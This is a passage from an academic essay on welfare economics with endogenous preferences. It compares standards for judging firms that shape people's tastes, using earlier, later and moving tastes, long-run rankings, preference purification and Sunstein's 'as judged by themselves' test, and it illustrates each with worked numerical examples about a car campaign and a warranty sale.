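Steedman's baker is worse off by both his earlier and his later tastes, but the two often rank outcomes differently, and the evaluator then has to choose between them. One example is the man who was content with his three-year-old car until a campaign made it look shabby. Suppose we could assign a number to how good each life is for him.

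| | Without the campaign (old car, no debt) | With the campaign (new car, a loan) |
|---|---|---|
| By his earlier tastes | 10 | 6 |
| By his later tastes | 4 | 9 |

He loses 4 from the campaign by the earlier-tastes standard and gains 5 by the later-tastes standard. He loses 1 by the moving standard, because he had 10 before and has 9 now.

Choosing between these verdicts is a moral question. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. One way to test a rule is to ask what a firm could gain under it by shaping people's tastes, and what worthwhile learning it would treat as harmful.

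### Earlier tastes

Under the earlier-tastes standard, a firm gets no credit for making people want its product. It has to offer them something they already valued. But the firm may still benefit from influence that happened long enough ago. If a carmaker runs a small campaign every year and a regulator judges each one by the tastes people had just before it, last year's campaign helps shape the tastes used to judge this year's. Every campaign might pass, even if people would have rejected the whole series at the start.

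Under this standard, much good education also counts as a loss. The reviewer of *The Affluent Society* had no desire for opera at eighteen, so his later evenings at the opera would count as wasted.

The economist Herbert Gintis suggests a partial answer in his 1974 paper on education, *Welfare Criteria with Endogenous Preferences*. In passages that Albert and Hahnel quote, he points out that people also have preferences about what to prefer. Someone may want to care more about poetry because it costs little and those who love it seem to get a great deal from it. If her earlier tastes include this wish, a poetry class she chooses can count as a gain. So can joining Alcoholics Anonymous, which Gintis mentions as an institution that helps people develop in ways they could not alone. But this does not help us evaluate learning that people neither wanted nor foresaw, including much of what children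 learn at school.

Some people have no earlier tastes to consult. *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous* (Mattauch and Hepburn, 2016) describes evidence that people who move from a city with good public transport to one built around cars tend to own fewer cars there, apparently because they bring their habits with them. A planner who designs a new district therefore influences how its residents will want to travel. Some of those residents are not yet born, so nobody can ask them how they would like their tastes to develop.

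### Later tastes

Under the later-tastes standard, opera lessons count as a benefit, but so can a firm's success in changing people's tastes, even if its own product becomes no more attractive to them. Suppose that after the campaign the man still rated life with the new car at 6, but now rated life with the old one at 4. By his later tastes he would have gained 2, although he valued the new car no more than before.

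The standard case for competitive markets is that they give people what they want as far as resources allow. Robert Pollak, who discussed the problem in *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis* (1978), remarked that if tastes are malleable enough, this may only show that "people come to want what they get" (quoted by Albert and Hahnel). Gintis similarly objected to judging economic institutions by the preferences of people whom those institutions had prepared to take part in them. If a town's schools teach children to want the jobs its mill offers, the match between jobs and wants shows that the arrangement is stable, but it may not be good for the children.

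People may also change their own wants deliberately. Albert and Hahnel argue that people who know how their choices affect their tastes have reason to develop a taste for things they expect to be cheap. This may be sensible for each person, but a firm that had made the alternatives expensive could then cite its customers' satisfaction as evidence that it had served them well.

If we judged outcomes by people's later tastes, some good education would count as a loss. For example, a strict school might teach its pupils to value independence so much that they resent their years there.

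### The moving standard

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers a person who knows that if she marries she will prefer being unmarried, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. He concludes that what she ought to do for her own good depends only on how she would feel about each life while leading it. In the car example, this rule excludes the 6 and the 4, because the man never has the new car with his earlier tastes or the old car with his later ones. That leaves the 10 and the 9, as under the moving standard.

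This comparison is meaningful only if the two sets of tastes share a scale, and, as we saw with Becker and Murphy's theory, people's purchases cannot establish one. If we add 3 to both figures for his later tastes, making them 7 and 12, the moving standard gives a gain of 2 instead of a loss of 1. If we instead double the original later figures to 8 and 18, it gives a gain of 8. The evaluator therefore has to know that a 9 by his later tastes is a slightly worse life than a 10 by his earlier ones.

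The same difficulty arises when comparing two people. John Harsanyi worked on both problems, and his *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953) was among the first journal articles on changing tastes. In his better-known work on comparisons between people, he asked the evaluator to imagine having an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. Here, the evaluator might ask an outsider whether she would rather be the man with the old car and his old tastes, or the man with the new car, the loan and his new tastes. Two thoughtful outsiders could give different answers, and the scale would then depend on which of them the evaluator asked.

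Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that the problem goes beyond measurement, because a theory can become incoherent if it says that our desires determine what is good for us and our preferences determine what is better for us. Suppose a person gives a life a positive rating if she wants it and a negative rating if she does not. If she marries, she will rate marriage at 2 and single life at 5. If she stays single, she will rate marriage at 3 and single life at −1. Judged by what she wants while living each life, marriage is good for her (2) and single life is bad for her (−1). But by the preferences she has when married, single life is better for her than marriage (5 against 2), so a bad life would be better for her than a good one.

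If an evaluator could solve these problems, the moving standard would make sense of the claim, which Albert and Hahnel attribute to John Stuart Mill, that some tastes are superior because people who have them can get more pleasure from satisfying them. A cultivated person finds endless interest in nature, art and history. On this reading, a poetry lesson can make someone better off even if she did not want it beforehand.

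But the moving standard would also let a producer score well by making people easy to please. An employer that trained its staff to expect little could claim the same credit as one that raised wages, provided both workforces ended up equally satisfied. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, asks whether changing one's desires to fit the world is as reasonable as changing the world to fit one's desires. *Well-Being, The Self, and Radical Change* (2019) raises a related objection to choosing whichever future would contain the most welfare. Many very radical changes do not seem good for the person who undergoes them, even if the person she becomes would do well.

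The moving standard also counts against learning that makes people harder to satisfy. A woman who comes to care about fair treatment at work may be less content in the same job, though few of us would say she should have stayed as she was.

### Agreement and compromise

Steedman considers ranking the two situations by both sets of tastes and hoping that the rankings agree. In the car example they disagree, so the agreement rule doesn't rank the situations. This doesn't mean they are equally good. Suppose the carmaker also offers free servicing, worth 1 to the man by either set of tastes, which raises the value of his life with the new car to 7 and 10. Both sets of tastes rank this above the new car without servicing, but the rule still doesn't settle whether he would have been better off without the campaign. If unranked situations were equally good, the new car would be exactly as good as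 the old one both with and without the servicing, which is impossible.

Under this rule, the firm would have to add something worth more than 4 by his earlier tastes to make him better off. If the servicing were worth 5 by both sets of tastes, the value of life with the new car would rise to 11 and 14, and he would be better off by both.

A firm cannot win approval under the agreement rule just by persuading people, but it can escape blame. If a mediocre campaign sells the man the car but leaves him regretting the purchase, he is worse off by both sets of tastes. If a more thorough campaign leaves him glad he bought the car, the evaluator can no longer say that the firm harmed him. The opera lover's teachers would also get neither blame nor credit.

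It also seems wrong to let earlier tastes prevent us from judging one outcome better than another when those tastes rest on a mistake. Steedman asks how to combine two rankings if a situation is slightly better by a well-informed ranking but far worse by an ill-informed one. If a parent once opposed vaccinating her child because she believed the vaccine was poison, the strength of her opposition is no reason to think that vaccination harmed the child.

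A weighted compromise always gives an answer. If earlier tastes receive a weight of w and later tastes receive the rest, the man's gain is

−4w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 9w.

With equal weights he gains 0.5, but he loses if earlier tastes receive more than 5/9 of the weight. This calculation requires both sets of tastes to be measured in the same unit, though their zeros can differ. Adding 3 to both figures for later tastes changes neither result, while doubling those figures raises the gain with equal weights from 0.5 to 3.

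The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a rule of this kind for personal decisions in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He thinks that someone whose values will change should give weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. The result then depends on which selves count. If the man never sees the campaign, he never acquires the later tastes by which his old life rates only a 4, so it seems odd to count that rating. If we leave it out, life without the campaign is worth 10. Life with the campaign is worth 7.5, the average of 6 and 9, so he loses 2.5 instead of gaining 0.5. However, this version of the rule needs a common zero as well as a common unit.

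If a rule gives later tastes any weight, a firm can gain by making them more intense. If the campaign had made the man rate life with the new car at 20, it would easily pass a rule that weights both sets of tastes equally. Weighting each set by how long he holds it would favour firms that reach people in childhood. Giving most of the weight to earlier tastes would prevent that, but it would again treat much unexpected learning as a loss.

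### Long-run tastes

In 1971 von Weizsäcker proposed a rule that avoids comparing the intensity of different tastes. As Albert and Hahnel explain it, one way of life ranks above another if a person could move from the second to the first by a series of steps, each of which seemed to him an improvement given his tastes at the time. His tastes may change along the way.

Such steps might lead in a circle. Albert and Hahnel quote the philosopher Jon Elster's fantasy of a walker who never has to go uphill, because the landscape changes as he moves. If it can change in any way, he may go downhill all day and finish where he started. An evaluator could not rank situations by a series of improvements that led back to its starting point.

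Von Weizsäcker later showed that, under certain conditions, people's bias towards what they are used to rules out such circles. He calls preferences adaptive if anyone who prefers a new situation while used to the old one would still prefer it after getting used to it. With adaptive preferences, a man living in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after settling there.

A simple version of the proof assumes that people value a situation most when they are used to it. Write U(B|A) for the value a person places on situation B when he is used to situation A. If he moves from A to B because B seems better, then U(B|A) > U(A|A). Getting used to B never lowers the value he places on it, so U(B|B) ≥ U(B|A). Therefore U(B|B) > U(A|A), which means that each improvement raises the value he places on the situation he is used to. He cannot return to A by a series of improvements,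 because that value would have to fall back to U(A|A).

This version uses utilities that are comparable across tastes, just as the moving standard does. Von Weizsäcker's full theorem uses only rankings, but needs other assumptions, including that people prefer more to less and that small differences between situations do not cause sudden jumps in preference. Without such assumptions, adaptive preferences can still lead in a circle. In his example, a person used to situation A ranks three situations B, A, C. When used to B, the person ranks them C, B, A, and when used to C, A, C, B. The person never regrets a move, but goes from A to B to C and back to A. If these were phone contracts, the company could charge a fee for each switch. Von Weizsäcker's *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) states the result in both directions, so that series of improvements avoid circles if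 and only if preferences are adaptive.

The man with the car values each life most when he is used to it. He would not switch directly from the old car to the new one, because 6 is less than 10, or back, because 4 is less than 9. The long-run rule ranks the two lives only if he could get from one to the other through situations in between, such as owning a slightly newer car. If the figures are comparable and he values each of those situations most when used to it, any such path must lead from the new car, at 9, to the old one, at 10. But if we add 3 to both later figures, making them 7 and 12, any path must lead from the old car, at 10, to the new one, at 12. The evaluator would need to know his preferences at every step to find out which path exists.

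Even if a path exists, Pollak denies that it must lead to a better life. Albert and Hahnel quote his example of a nonsmoker who would rather not smoke at all than smoke three packs a day, but would choose half a pack over nothing. Once used to half a pack, he chooses a whole pack, and so on until he is a heavy smoker. His choices never lead back to where he started, and every step seemed an improvement, but Pollak is unwilling to conclude that the man is better off. He thinks the man took the steps because he did not understand how habits form.

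Von Weizsäcker assumes that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even when they know their tastes will change along the way, provided they don't expect the series to lead back to where they started. He considers this a weak assumption. It is plausible for people whose incomes are rising, but a nonsmoker who foresaw smoking three packs a day would probably refuse the first cigarette. Ruling out circular series makes the ranking consistent but does not show that a life is better because it comes later in the series.

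Pollak also objected that von Weizsäcker's 1971 model had only two goods, and showed that with more goods a long-run utility function exists only in special cases. The later theorem deals with this by restricting how preferences can vary.

Under the long-run rule, a firm has a good reason to move in small steps, such as a free trial followed by a slightly better model every year. The rule is also biased against learning that is unpleasant at first. Someone who would love playing the violin after five years may dislike every lesson in the first year. No series of improvements leads her to the violin, but practising a little less each month may well be a series of improvements that leads her away from it.

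Pollak considered asking instead whether a person would accept a change if she took full account of its effect on her tastes. He found this hard to reconcile with a theory in which people form habits without noticing, but Albert and Hahnel think it is the right approach. It works well in both examples, because the smoker would probably refuse and the violinist might accept. But Gintis points out that people can only infer how satisfied they would be with tastes they have never had. The decision also depends on how much the person now cares about satisfying tastes she does not yet have, and a firm can try to influence that too.

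### Ignoring preferences the producer created

The circularity comes from tastes that the producer has shaped, so an evaluator might ignore those tastes. The carmaker could then claim no credit for satisfying a want that its campaign had created. If the carmaker alone had changed the man's tastes, this proposal would give the same loss of 4 as the earlier-tastes standard.

The proposal prevents the most obvious abuse, but Hayek's example of literature counts against it, because Trollope would get no credit for the pleasure of readers who came to love novels by reading his.

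Firms could also avoid the rule if each caused only part of a change in taste. If ten carmakers contributed equally to the man's discontent, an evaluator who considered them one at a time could ignore only a tenth of his new taste in each case. Treating the industry as a single producer would help in this example, but firms' influence also reaches people through neighbours and films, and it is hard to say where it ends.

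There may also be no uninfluenced tastes to go back to. Migrants' brand preferences, as we saw, reflect their old surroundings for decades. Mattauch and Hepburn add that a government cannot avoid influencing how people want to travel, because leaving a city as it is also shapes their tastes. Planners who ignored every preference that transport policy had affected would know very little about what residents want from transport.

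The proposal is least convincing when a created want counts against the producer. Suppose a tobacco company gets a woman addicted to cigarettes and then doubles the price. An evaluator who ignored her craving would conclude that she would lose almost nothing by giving up smoking, and would miss most of the harm. It would be fairer to give the company no credit for satisfying the craving but still hold it responsible for the suffering the craving causes.

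The right standard also depends on the decision. Before the campaign, a regulator can ask whether the man would be better off if it never ran. Afterwards, taking away his new car would move him from 9 to 4 by the only tastes he now has. The regulator could reasonably let him keep the car and still blame the carmaker for the campaign. Similarly, the pedestrians in Galbraith's example need hospital beds even if the doctor is to blame for running them over.

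## Correct the preferences before using them

The rules for choosing between earlier and later tastes accept both sets of tastes as they are. Many economists would correct them first. If a salesman has talked a customer into overvaluing a product, they would work out what she would want without the mistake and judge the sale by that. This is called preference laundering, or preference purification in Hausman's term. It might remove the need to choose between old and new tastes, because both may be distorted versions of one underlying preference.

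### Separating the preference from the bias

*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) sets out the usual method, which amounts to the equation

U(x, f) = V(x) + b(x, f).

Here U is the value a person seems to put on option x when she chooses in context f. V is what x is really worth to her, whatever the context, and b is the bias that the context introduces. The evaluator observes U, subtracts b and judges welfare by V.

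Suppose a shop sells a five-year warranty on a washing machine for 60. A customer reading the offer at home would pay at most 40 for it. In the shop, after a salesman's pitch, she would pay up to 85, so she buys it. Let V be the warranty's true value to her. If V is 40, the pitch biased her by 45 and she has lost 20. If V is 85, she undervalued the warranty by 45 at home and has gained 25. Her choices show only that her bias was 45 higher in the shop than at home. V could also be below 40 or above 85, if both settings biased her in the same direction.

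To go further, the evaluator has to know how the pitch worked. Suppose one machine in ten breaks down during the five years and the repair costs 300. The warranty then saves the customer 30 on average, and at home she would pay another 10 for peace of mind, so she values it at 40. If the salesman tells her that one machine in four breaks down, she expects to save 75 and values the warranty at 85. Correcting the odds brings her valuation back to 40. But suppose he instead gives her the right odds and describes a flooded kitchen so vividly that peace of mind becomes worth 55 to her. She again values the warranty at 85, but the evaluator can't determine from facts about washing machines whether the 10 or the 55 is mistaken.

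### Correcting beliefs and reasoning

An evaluator can correct for the false odds by using informed preferences, which people form from accurate information and considered judgement. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) distinguishes these from the actual preferences people happen to have and from the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. The comparison between pharmacists and other buyers of aspirin relied on much the same idea.

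Even critics of preference laundering, such as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept some corrections of this kind. In some energy markets, competing suppliers offer identical products under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Calling this a mistake is reasonable because anyone can rank the tariffs by price without asking what the customer thinks of them.

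Fumagalli considers the ideal version untenable, and the warranty illustrates one difficulty. Taken literally, complete information would include whether this customer's machine will break down. If she knew that, she would want the warranty only if the machine was going to need a repair, and her preference would no longer show what cover is worth to someone who cannot know.

Other methods correct the way people weigh outcomes. Suppose an energy-saving appliance has an even chance of gaining its buyer €1,500 or losing her €1,000. If she weighs gains and losses equally, it is worth ½ × 1,500 − ½ × 1,000 = €250 to her. If she gives losses double weight, it is worth −€250. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 that an evaluator should estimate from people's choices how much extra weight they give to losses, and then remove it. Their method would give the appliance a value of €250.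 Infante and colleagues explain that it was meant for cases such as a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The method treats the extra weight as a bias, though some people may simply mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it.

### Relying on choices that agree

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed an approach in 2009 that does not require the evaluator to find V. The evaluator first separates the options from the "ancillary conditions", features of the setting that may affect people's choices but that the evaluator treats as irrelevant to their welfare. An example is the position of a cake on a cafeteria counter. The evaluator then discards choices made in conditions that impaired the person's ability to take in or use information. Among the remaining choices, one option ranks above another only if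 the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Where the choices still conflict, Bernheim and Rangel advise the evaluator "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

In one of Bernheim's examples, a man has a ticket for a standing place at a football match. He would sell it for €20 when he is thinking about his career, €30 when he is thinking about the game, and €100 when he wrongly believes it is for a seat. The evaluator discards the €100 and concludes that using the ticket is worth between €20 and €30 to him.

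If the salesman gave false odds, the evaluator discards the customer's choice in the shop and concludes that she lost 20. If he described the flooded kitchen, both of her valuations count. The warranty would then be a clear gain at a price of 30 and a clear loss at 90, but at 60 the evaluator could not say whether she gained or lost.

That is a reasonable answer about one customer, but a firm could exploit the rule. A pitch without any demonstrable error adds a context in which people buy, which is enough to turn a clear loss into an ambiguous case. If the firm delivers the pitch whenever anyone considers the warranty, the customer's choices agree across contexts because the firm has made all the contexts alike. The evaluator then observes only the 85 and records a clear gain of 25.

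### Whether there is a true preference to recover

In a 1990 experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. The median answer was $7.12. Other students, who chose between receiving a mug and receiving money, valued it at $3.12, although both groups could leave with either a mug or money. Having been given the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

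Infante and colleagues argue that preference laundering assumes each student has an inner rational agent whose consistent preferences give the correct answer, and a psychological shell around that agent that distorts its choices. Economists have described the shell's biases in detail, but few have explained how the inner agent would arrive at V.

The critics imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise just like Joe, an ordinary man. Joe is more likely to take cream cake when the cafeteria displays it prominently. SuperReasoner's choice might also depend on the display, because knowing precisely what the cake would do to his arteries would not settle how much he wanted it.

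Fumagalli replies that informed preferences do not require an inner agent. They have to be consistent and rest on accurate information, and an evaluator can check both without knowing the psychological process that produced the preferences. He adds that inconsistent preferences expose people to sure losses, and that people in experiments are often willing to revise inconsistent choices once they notice the inconsistency. When willingness to pay varies with framing, he thinks evaluators can still set upper and lower bounds on it.

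This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it does not help with the flooded kitchen. The customer knows the odds, and she may rank all her options consistently at home and again in the shop. Both sets of preferences would then meet Fumagalli's conditions but still differ on whether the warranty was worth 60.

Such a disagreement may have no correct answer. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts for the sake of argument that people ought to have precise and consistent preferences, but points out that there may be several equally good ways of making a vague preference precise. In one example, someone is choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large flat near nature with a long one. She might choose the large flat if the estate agent's office displays beautiful pictures of nature, although she would agree that the pictures are irrelevant. If she has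 never settled how much commuting she would accept for more space and greenery, neither choice has to be a mistake, and the evaluator has no precise preference to recover. An estate agent can therefore influence how she settles it without distorting a precise preference she already had.

### Looking for coherence with other attitudes

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends preference purification by appealing to structural rationality (how well a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how she reasons). On a coherence account, the evaluator relies on whichever of a customer's preferences best fits her other attitudes.

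*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* gives the example of Simon, who always chooses cake over fruit at work but deeply regrets it when he is training for a marathon. His regret and his wish to run well fit a preference for fruit better than a preference for cake. Similarly, if the warranty customer usually prefers to save up for repairs and was annoyed with herself the next day, these attitudes support the valuation of 40.

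This approach suits small interventions, such as moving a cake along a counter, which is unlikely to change anyone's wish to run a marathon. A larger intervention may also change the attitudes that the evaluator would use to choose between the preferences. When Ljubljana announced that it would close its city centre to cars, many people protested, but approval was high once the car-free zone existed. Residents may have learned that the shops would survive, in which case the evaluator can use their better-informed preference. But living with the zone may also have changed how much they liked being outside or how much they minded a slower journey. Each preference would then be consistent with the attitudes they held at the time. Accounts based on people's deeper values have the same weakness, according to the article, since these values can change too.

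An advertiser can have the same effect on one person. Suppose the car campaign taught the man with the three-year-old car to see his car as a measure of his success. His embarrassment about the old car, his pride in the new one and his plans for promotion would all fit his new taste. As with the agreement rule, a taste would therefore be more likely to pass a coherence test if a thorough campaign produced it than if a superficial one did.

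### Preferences that people help to choose

People sometimes bring about such changes in themselves. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Bernheim, Braghieri, Martínez-Marquina and Zuckerman model people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When these people think about the future, they give weight to both their current worldview and the one they expect to have. In the model, a trait called mindset flexibility determines these weights.

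Suppose a woman rates a life with the violin at 4 by her current outlook and at 12 by the outlook she would acquire, and rates a life without it at 7. If she gives weight m to the later outlook, the violin is worth 4(1 − m) + 12m = 4 + 8m to her. She will take it up if m is more than 3/8.

She helped choose the new outlook, which is some reason to treat it as her own. But the theory mainly explains how she decides, and an evaluator could still think she gave too much weight to one outlook or the other. A producer can also influence the choice. A gym that sells membership as a new identity may raise her expected satisfaction from 8 to 12 while her actual satisfaction stays at 8.

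### Treating preferences as evidence

The article on environmental economics proposes that evaluators stop looking for a single true preference. Like Hausman and McPherson, it treats preferences only as evidence of welfare. When someone's preferences vary between contexts and the evaluator has no good reason to discard any of them, the article treats her as having one fuzzy preference that specifies a range.

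If losses count twice as much as gains in one context and the same as gains in another, the energy-saving appliance is worth between −€250 and €250. This range does not show whether the appliance is good for her, so the evaluator can look for other evidence, such as a randomized trial of how people fare with it. This evidence may favour one part of the range. However, the article argues that policymakers should not impose a policy if only evidence from outside the range supports it, because a legitimate policy must be compatible with what people themselves value.

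This method puts the effect of the car campaign on the man between −4, judged by his earlier tastes, and +5, judged by his later ones. But he had one definite preference before the campaign and has a different one now, whereas Thoma's flat-hunter is undecided. Treating the man's two preferences as a single fuzzy one allows the evaluation to continue, which is the article's main reason for doing so, but it does not show that his welfare is indeterminate.

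Fumagalli doubts that an evaluator can tell when preferences are reliable evidence without some theory of welfare. Hausman thinks it is enough to know that health, happiness and enjoyment generally make people's lives better. That may be enough if the new car has left the man poorer and unhappier, but not if he is poorer and happier.

When a policy requires a definite answer, someone must also decide how to use a range. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show that any method of turning such ranges into a complete ranking involves a normative choice. A cautious evaluator might value the warranty at 40, the bottom of its range, and find a loss of 20. Another might use the midpoint, 62.5, and find a gain of 2.5.

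Kolmar (2026) argues in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics* that nobody can infer definite welfare rankings from behaviour without assumptions about what people ought to care about. One difficulty is that the alternatives can be divided up in different ways. Thoma notes that a restaurant's décor may genuinely improve a meal, in which case it belongs to the option x and not to the context f. An evaluator could likewise describe the warranty sold after the pitch as a different product that also relieves a fear of floods, and the equation would then contain no bias to remove. Kolmar adds that people have no experience of novel alternatives, which is a particular problem for new products. He concludes that economists who use this approach claim to defer to people's own attitudes but in practice rely on claims about what is good for people whatever their attitudes.

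The flooded kitchen example supports Kolmar's point, because calling the customer's fear a bias requires a view about how much a person should worry. But some assumptions impose much less on people than others. Few customers would object to an evaluator who assumed they wanted to know the true odds of a breakdown, but many might object to one who decided how anxious they should be.

### When the seller shapes the facts, the setting and the reflection

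An evaluator can still correct false beliefs after a seller has misled people, provided that someone else knows the facts. Pharmacists could learn what aspirin contains without relying on Bayer's advertising. But if the maker of the washing machine has the only records of breakdowns and publishes misleading figures, the evaluator may believe them too, and wrongly conclude that the customer's preferences are informed.

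When the seller has shaped the setting, the evaluator needs to see what people choose in a setting the seller did not design. A cooling-off period may provide one. If most customers cancel the warranty after a few quiet days at home, the 40 deserves more weight, although they may also have forgotten a risk that the salesman was right to mention. If the firm sends them daily pictures of flooded kitchens during that period, the evaluator loses the comparison because the seller has shaped this setting too.

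If the seller has also shaped how people reflect, the evaluator can no longer use the coherence of their attitudes or their approval of their own preferences as an independent check. Treating preferences as evidence still works, but the evaluator has to set the range differently. In the article, the range is meant to prevent paternalism. But if the pitch has reached everyone in every setting, the range for the warranty contains only one figure, 85. The evaluator then could not go below 85 even with excellent evidence that the warranty relieves nobody's worries, so a safeguard meant for customers would protect the firm.

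The range would be better if it included the preferences of similar people whom the influence has not reached, such as the East Germans who could not receive Western television. Where no such people exist, the evaluator should let strong evidence of other kinds override the range. This weakens the protection against paternalism, so the evaluator should state what counts as evidence that a customer is worse off, such as her debts, her health or the hours she spends worrying about her washing machine.

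## Ask whether people are better off as judged by themselves

An evaluator could ask the warranty customer whether the salesman's pitch left her better off, instead of working out what she would want without it. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wanted nudges to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". A nudge is an intervention, such as a reminder or a default setting, that steers people towards an option without forbidding the others or making them much more expensive. Firms as well as governments nudge people, so one can hold a producer to the same standard.

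### Judged when, and knowing what?

Sunstein (2017) acknowledges in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that the standard is ambiguous. People might judge before or after the nudge, and with either their actual information and biases or full information and no biases.

The warranty customer's own judgement of whether buying the warranty would leave her better off depends on when she is asked and what she knows. At home she would have said it would leave her worse off, and in the shop she would have said better off. If the salesman had given her false odds of a breakdown, she would change her mind again on learning the true ones.

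Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes the standard to be what the person would say after the nudge if she had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no irrational ways of thinking. The evaluator then has to decide which ways of thinking are irrational. In one example, a worker pays £140 a month into a pension and a nudge would raise this to £200. She prefers £140 because she cares much less about her retired self than about her present one. If the evaluator considers this irrational and sets it aside, she would approve of the nudge. Otherwise she may well object.

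### Sunstein's cases

The timing of people's judgment makes no difference when they already have a clear preference that the nudge helps them satisfy. Sunstein gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, which he is glad to get, and he takes the medicines.

Sunstein thinks the standard also works for people who know they have a self-control problem. Ted, for example, smokes and wishes he could stop. After the government requires graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, he quits and is glad. He would have welcomed this result beforehand too.

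The standard gives no single answer when the nudge produces the preference. Mary prefers whichever health insurance plan she is given by default, whether it is the cheap Bronze plan, which covers less, or the expensive Gold plan. Thomas, who is seriously ill, agrees to an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Both will say they are better off whichever way they are steered.

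For such cases, Sunstein proposes examining people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people usually choose when they have to choose actively. With Mary, one might compare the medical bills of similar people on each plan, or see which plan well-informed people choose when neither is preselected. He thinks the standard still rules out some nudges. Gretchen starts eating salads, and likes them, after her employer moves them to the front of the cafeteria, but the nudge would fail the standard if she disliked them.

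In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) extend the same point to life-changing experiences, arguing that the standard is indeterminate there because people might be happy with whichever option they choose.

This standard leaves a firm much freedom. An insurer could start Mary on whichever plan earned it more, and she would approve. The standard would only stop it from selling her a plan she came to dislike.

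### Who decides which judgement counts?

Sunstein was answering Sugden, who argued in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the "as judged by themselves" standard. On one reading, people act against a judgement they themselves acknowledge. For example, Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from dinner guests who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him immediately. On the other reading, the standard refers to what people would judge if they made no errors. Sugden imagines Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and considers it sensible. An expert may believe that a better-informed Bill would welcome a nudge, but the actual Bill doesn't want one.

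Sugden considers the second reading paternalistic. It also relies on the inner rational agent that he and his co-authors had criticized. He accepts the first reading but doubts that it covers many people. Someone who ignores dietary advice may say that experts keep changing their minds, or that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives. Sugden guesses that people give such explanations more often than they admit to weak self-control.

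To test this, Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said they had some issue of self-control. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) objects that the question covered any problem, large or small, in any area of life. It also began by saying that many people believe they have such a problem, which is itself a nudge. He would rather see how many people use devices that restrain them. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked gamblers out of their accounts, and it was used about 3,000 times a week. That is roughly one in 900 users a week, or less than 6% in a year even if nobody used the button twice. This is better evidence than the survey, but it may understate the problem, because people with weak self-control may also fail to press the button.

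The more serious disagreement is about Thomas. Sugden points out that shortly before surgery, Thomas might read a medical website that stresses the dangers and wish he had refused the operation. His judgement of what is good for him depends on how he is thinking about the operation at the time, so a planner who chooses when to ask him largely determines his answer. His judgement therefore cannot show how the doctor should have presented the operation.

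Sunstein had already defended the standard in his comment as a limit on what paternalists do. He and Thaler openly accept a mild paternalism. He compares a nudge to a satellite navigation device, which is better than the driver at finding the route but leaves the destination to her. Sugden replies that if such devices are paternalistic, so are road atlases and hired gardeners, and the word no longer means much.

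The comparison works for Luke, who had chosen his destination, but not for Thomas, who had none. Sunstein accepts that the planner needs another measure of welfare in Thomas's case. Sugden is therefore right that Thomas's own judgement cannot settle whether he is better off. But an evaluator can ask more than once to find out whether a particular judgement would change in another setting.

### Asking before, after and after disclosure

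Pettigrew shows why it is not enough to ask people only afterwards whether they are better off. In his example, the government nudges a man who prefers to remain childless into adopting a child. The man bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge, although he would have rejected it beforehand. Pettigrew considers asking people both before and after, but looks for an alternative that draws on his rule of giving weight to past, present and future values. Asking twice at least reveals the disagreement between the two judgements. Asking a third time, after people learn how the influence worked, shows whether they still hold the new judgement.

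Suppose that a researcher randomly chooses 100 drivers to see the car campaign and another 100 not to. At the start, she asks everyone whether buying the new model on credit would make their life better than keeping their present car. She asks again two months later. She then explains that the firm designed its advertisements to make three-year-old cars look shabby, and asks once more. The comparison group hears the same explanation. In this invented example, the answers are:

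| Before | After two months | After the explanation | Saw the campaign | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 18 | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4 | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 3 | 4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 25 | 6 |
| No | Yes | No | 20 | 2 |
| No | No | No | 30 | 67 |
| **Total** | | | **100** | **100** |

In each group, 25 people said yes at the start. Two months later, 67 of those who had seen the campaign said yes, compared with 29 of the others. The campaign therefore accounts for about 38 of the 67 yes answers. Without a comparison group, one would infer 42. After the explanation, 43 people in the campaign group and 26 in the other said yes, so the difference fell to 17.

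The 18 people who saw the campaign and said yes every time already wanted the car. They judge the purchase good for them, but the firm deserves little credit for that judgement. Some of the 30 who always said no may have bought the car anyway. Those buyers acted against a judgement they held throughout, as Ted did when he smoked, so by this standard their purchases count against the firm no matter when the researcher asks them.

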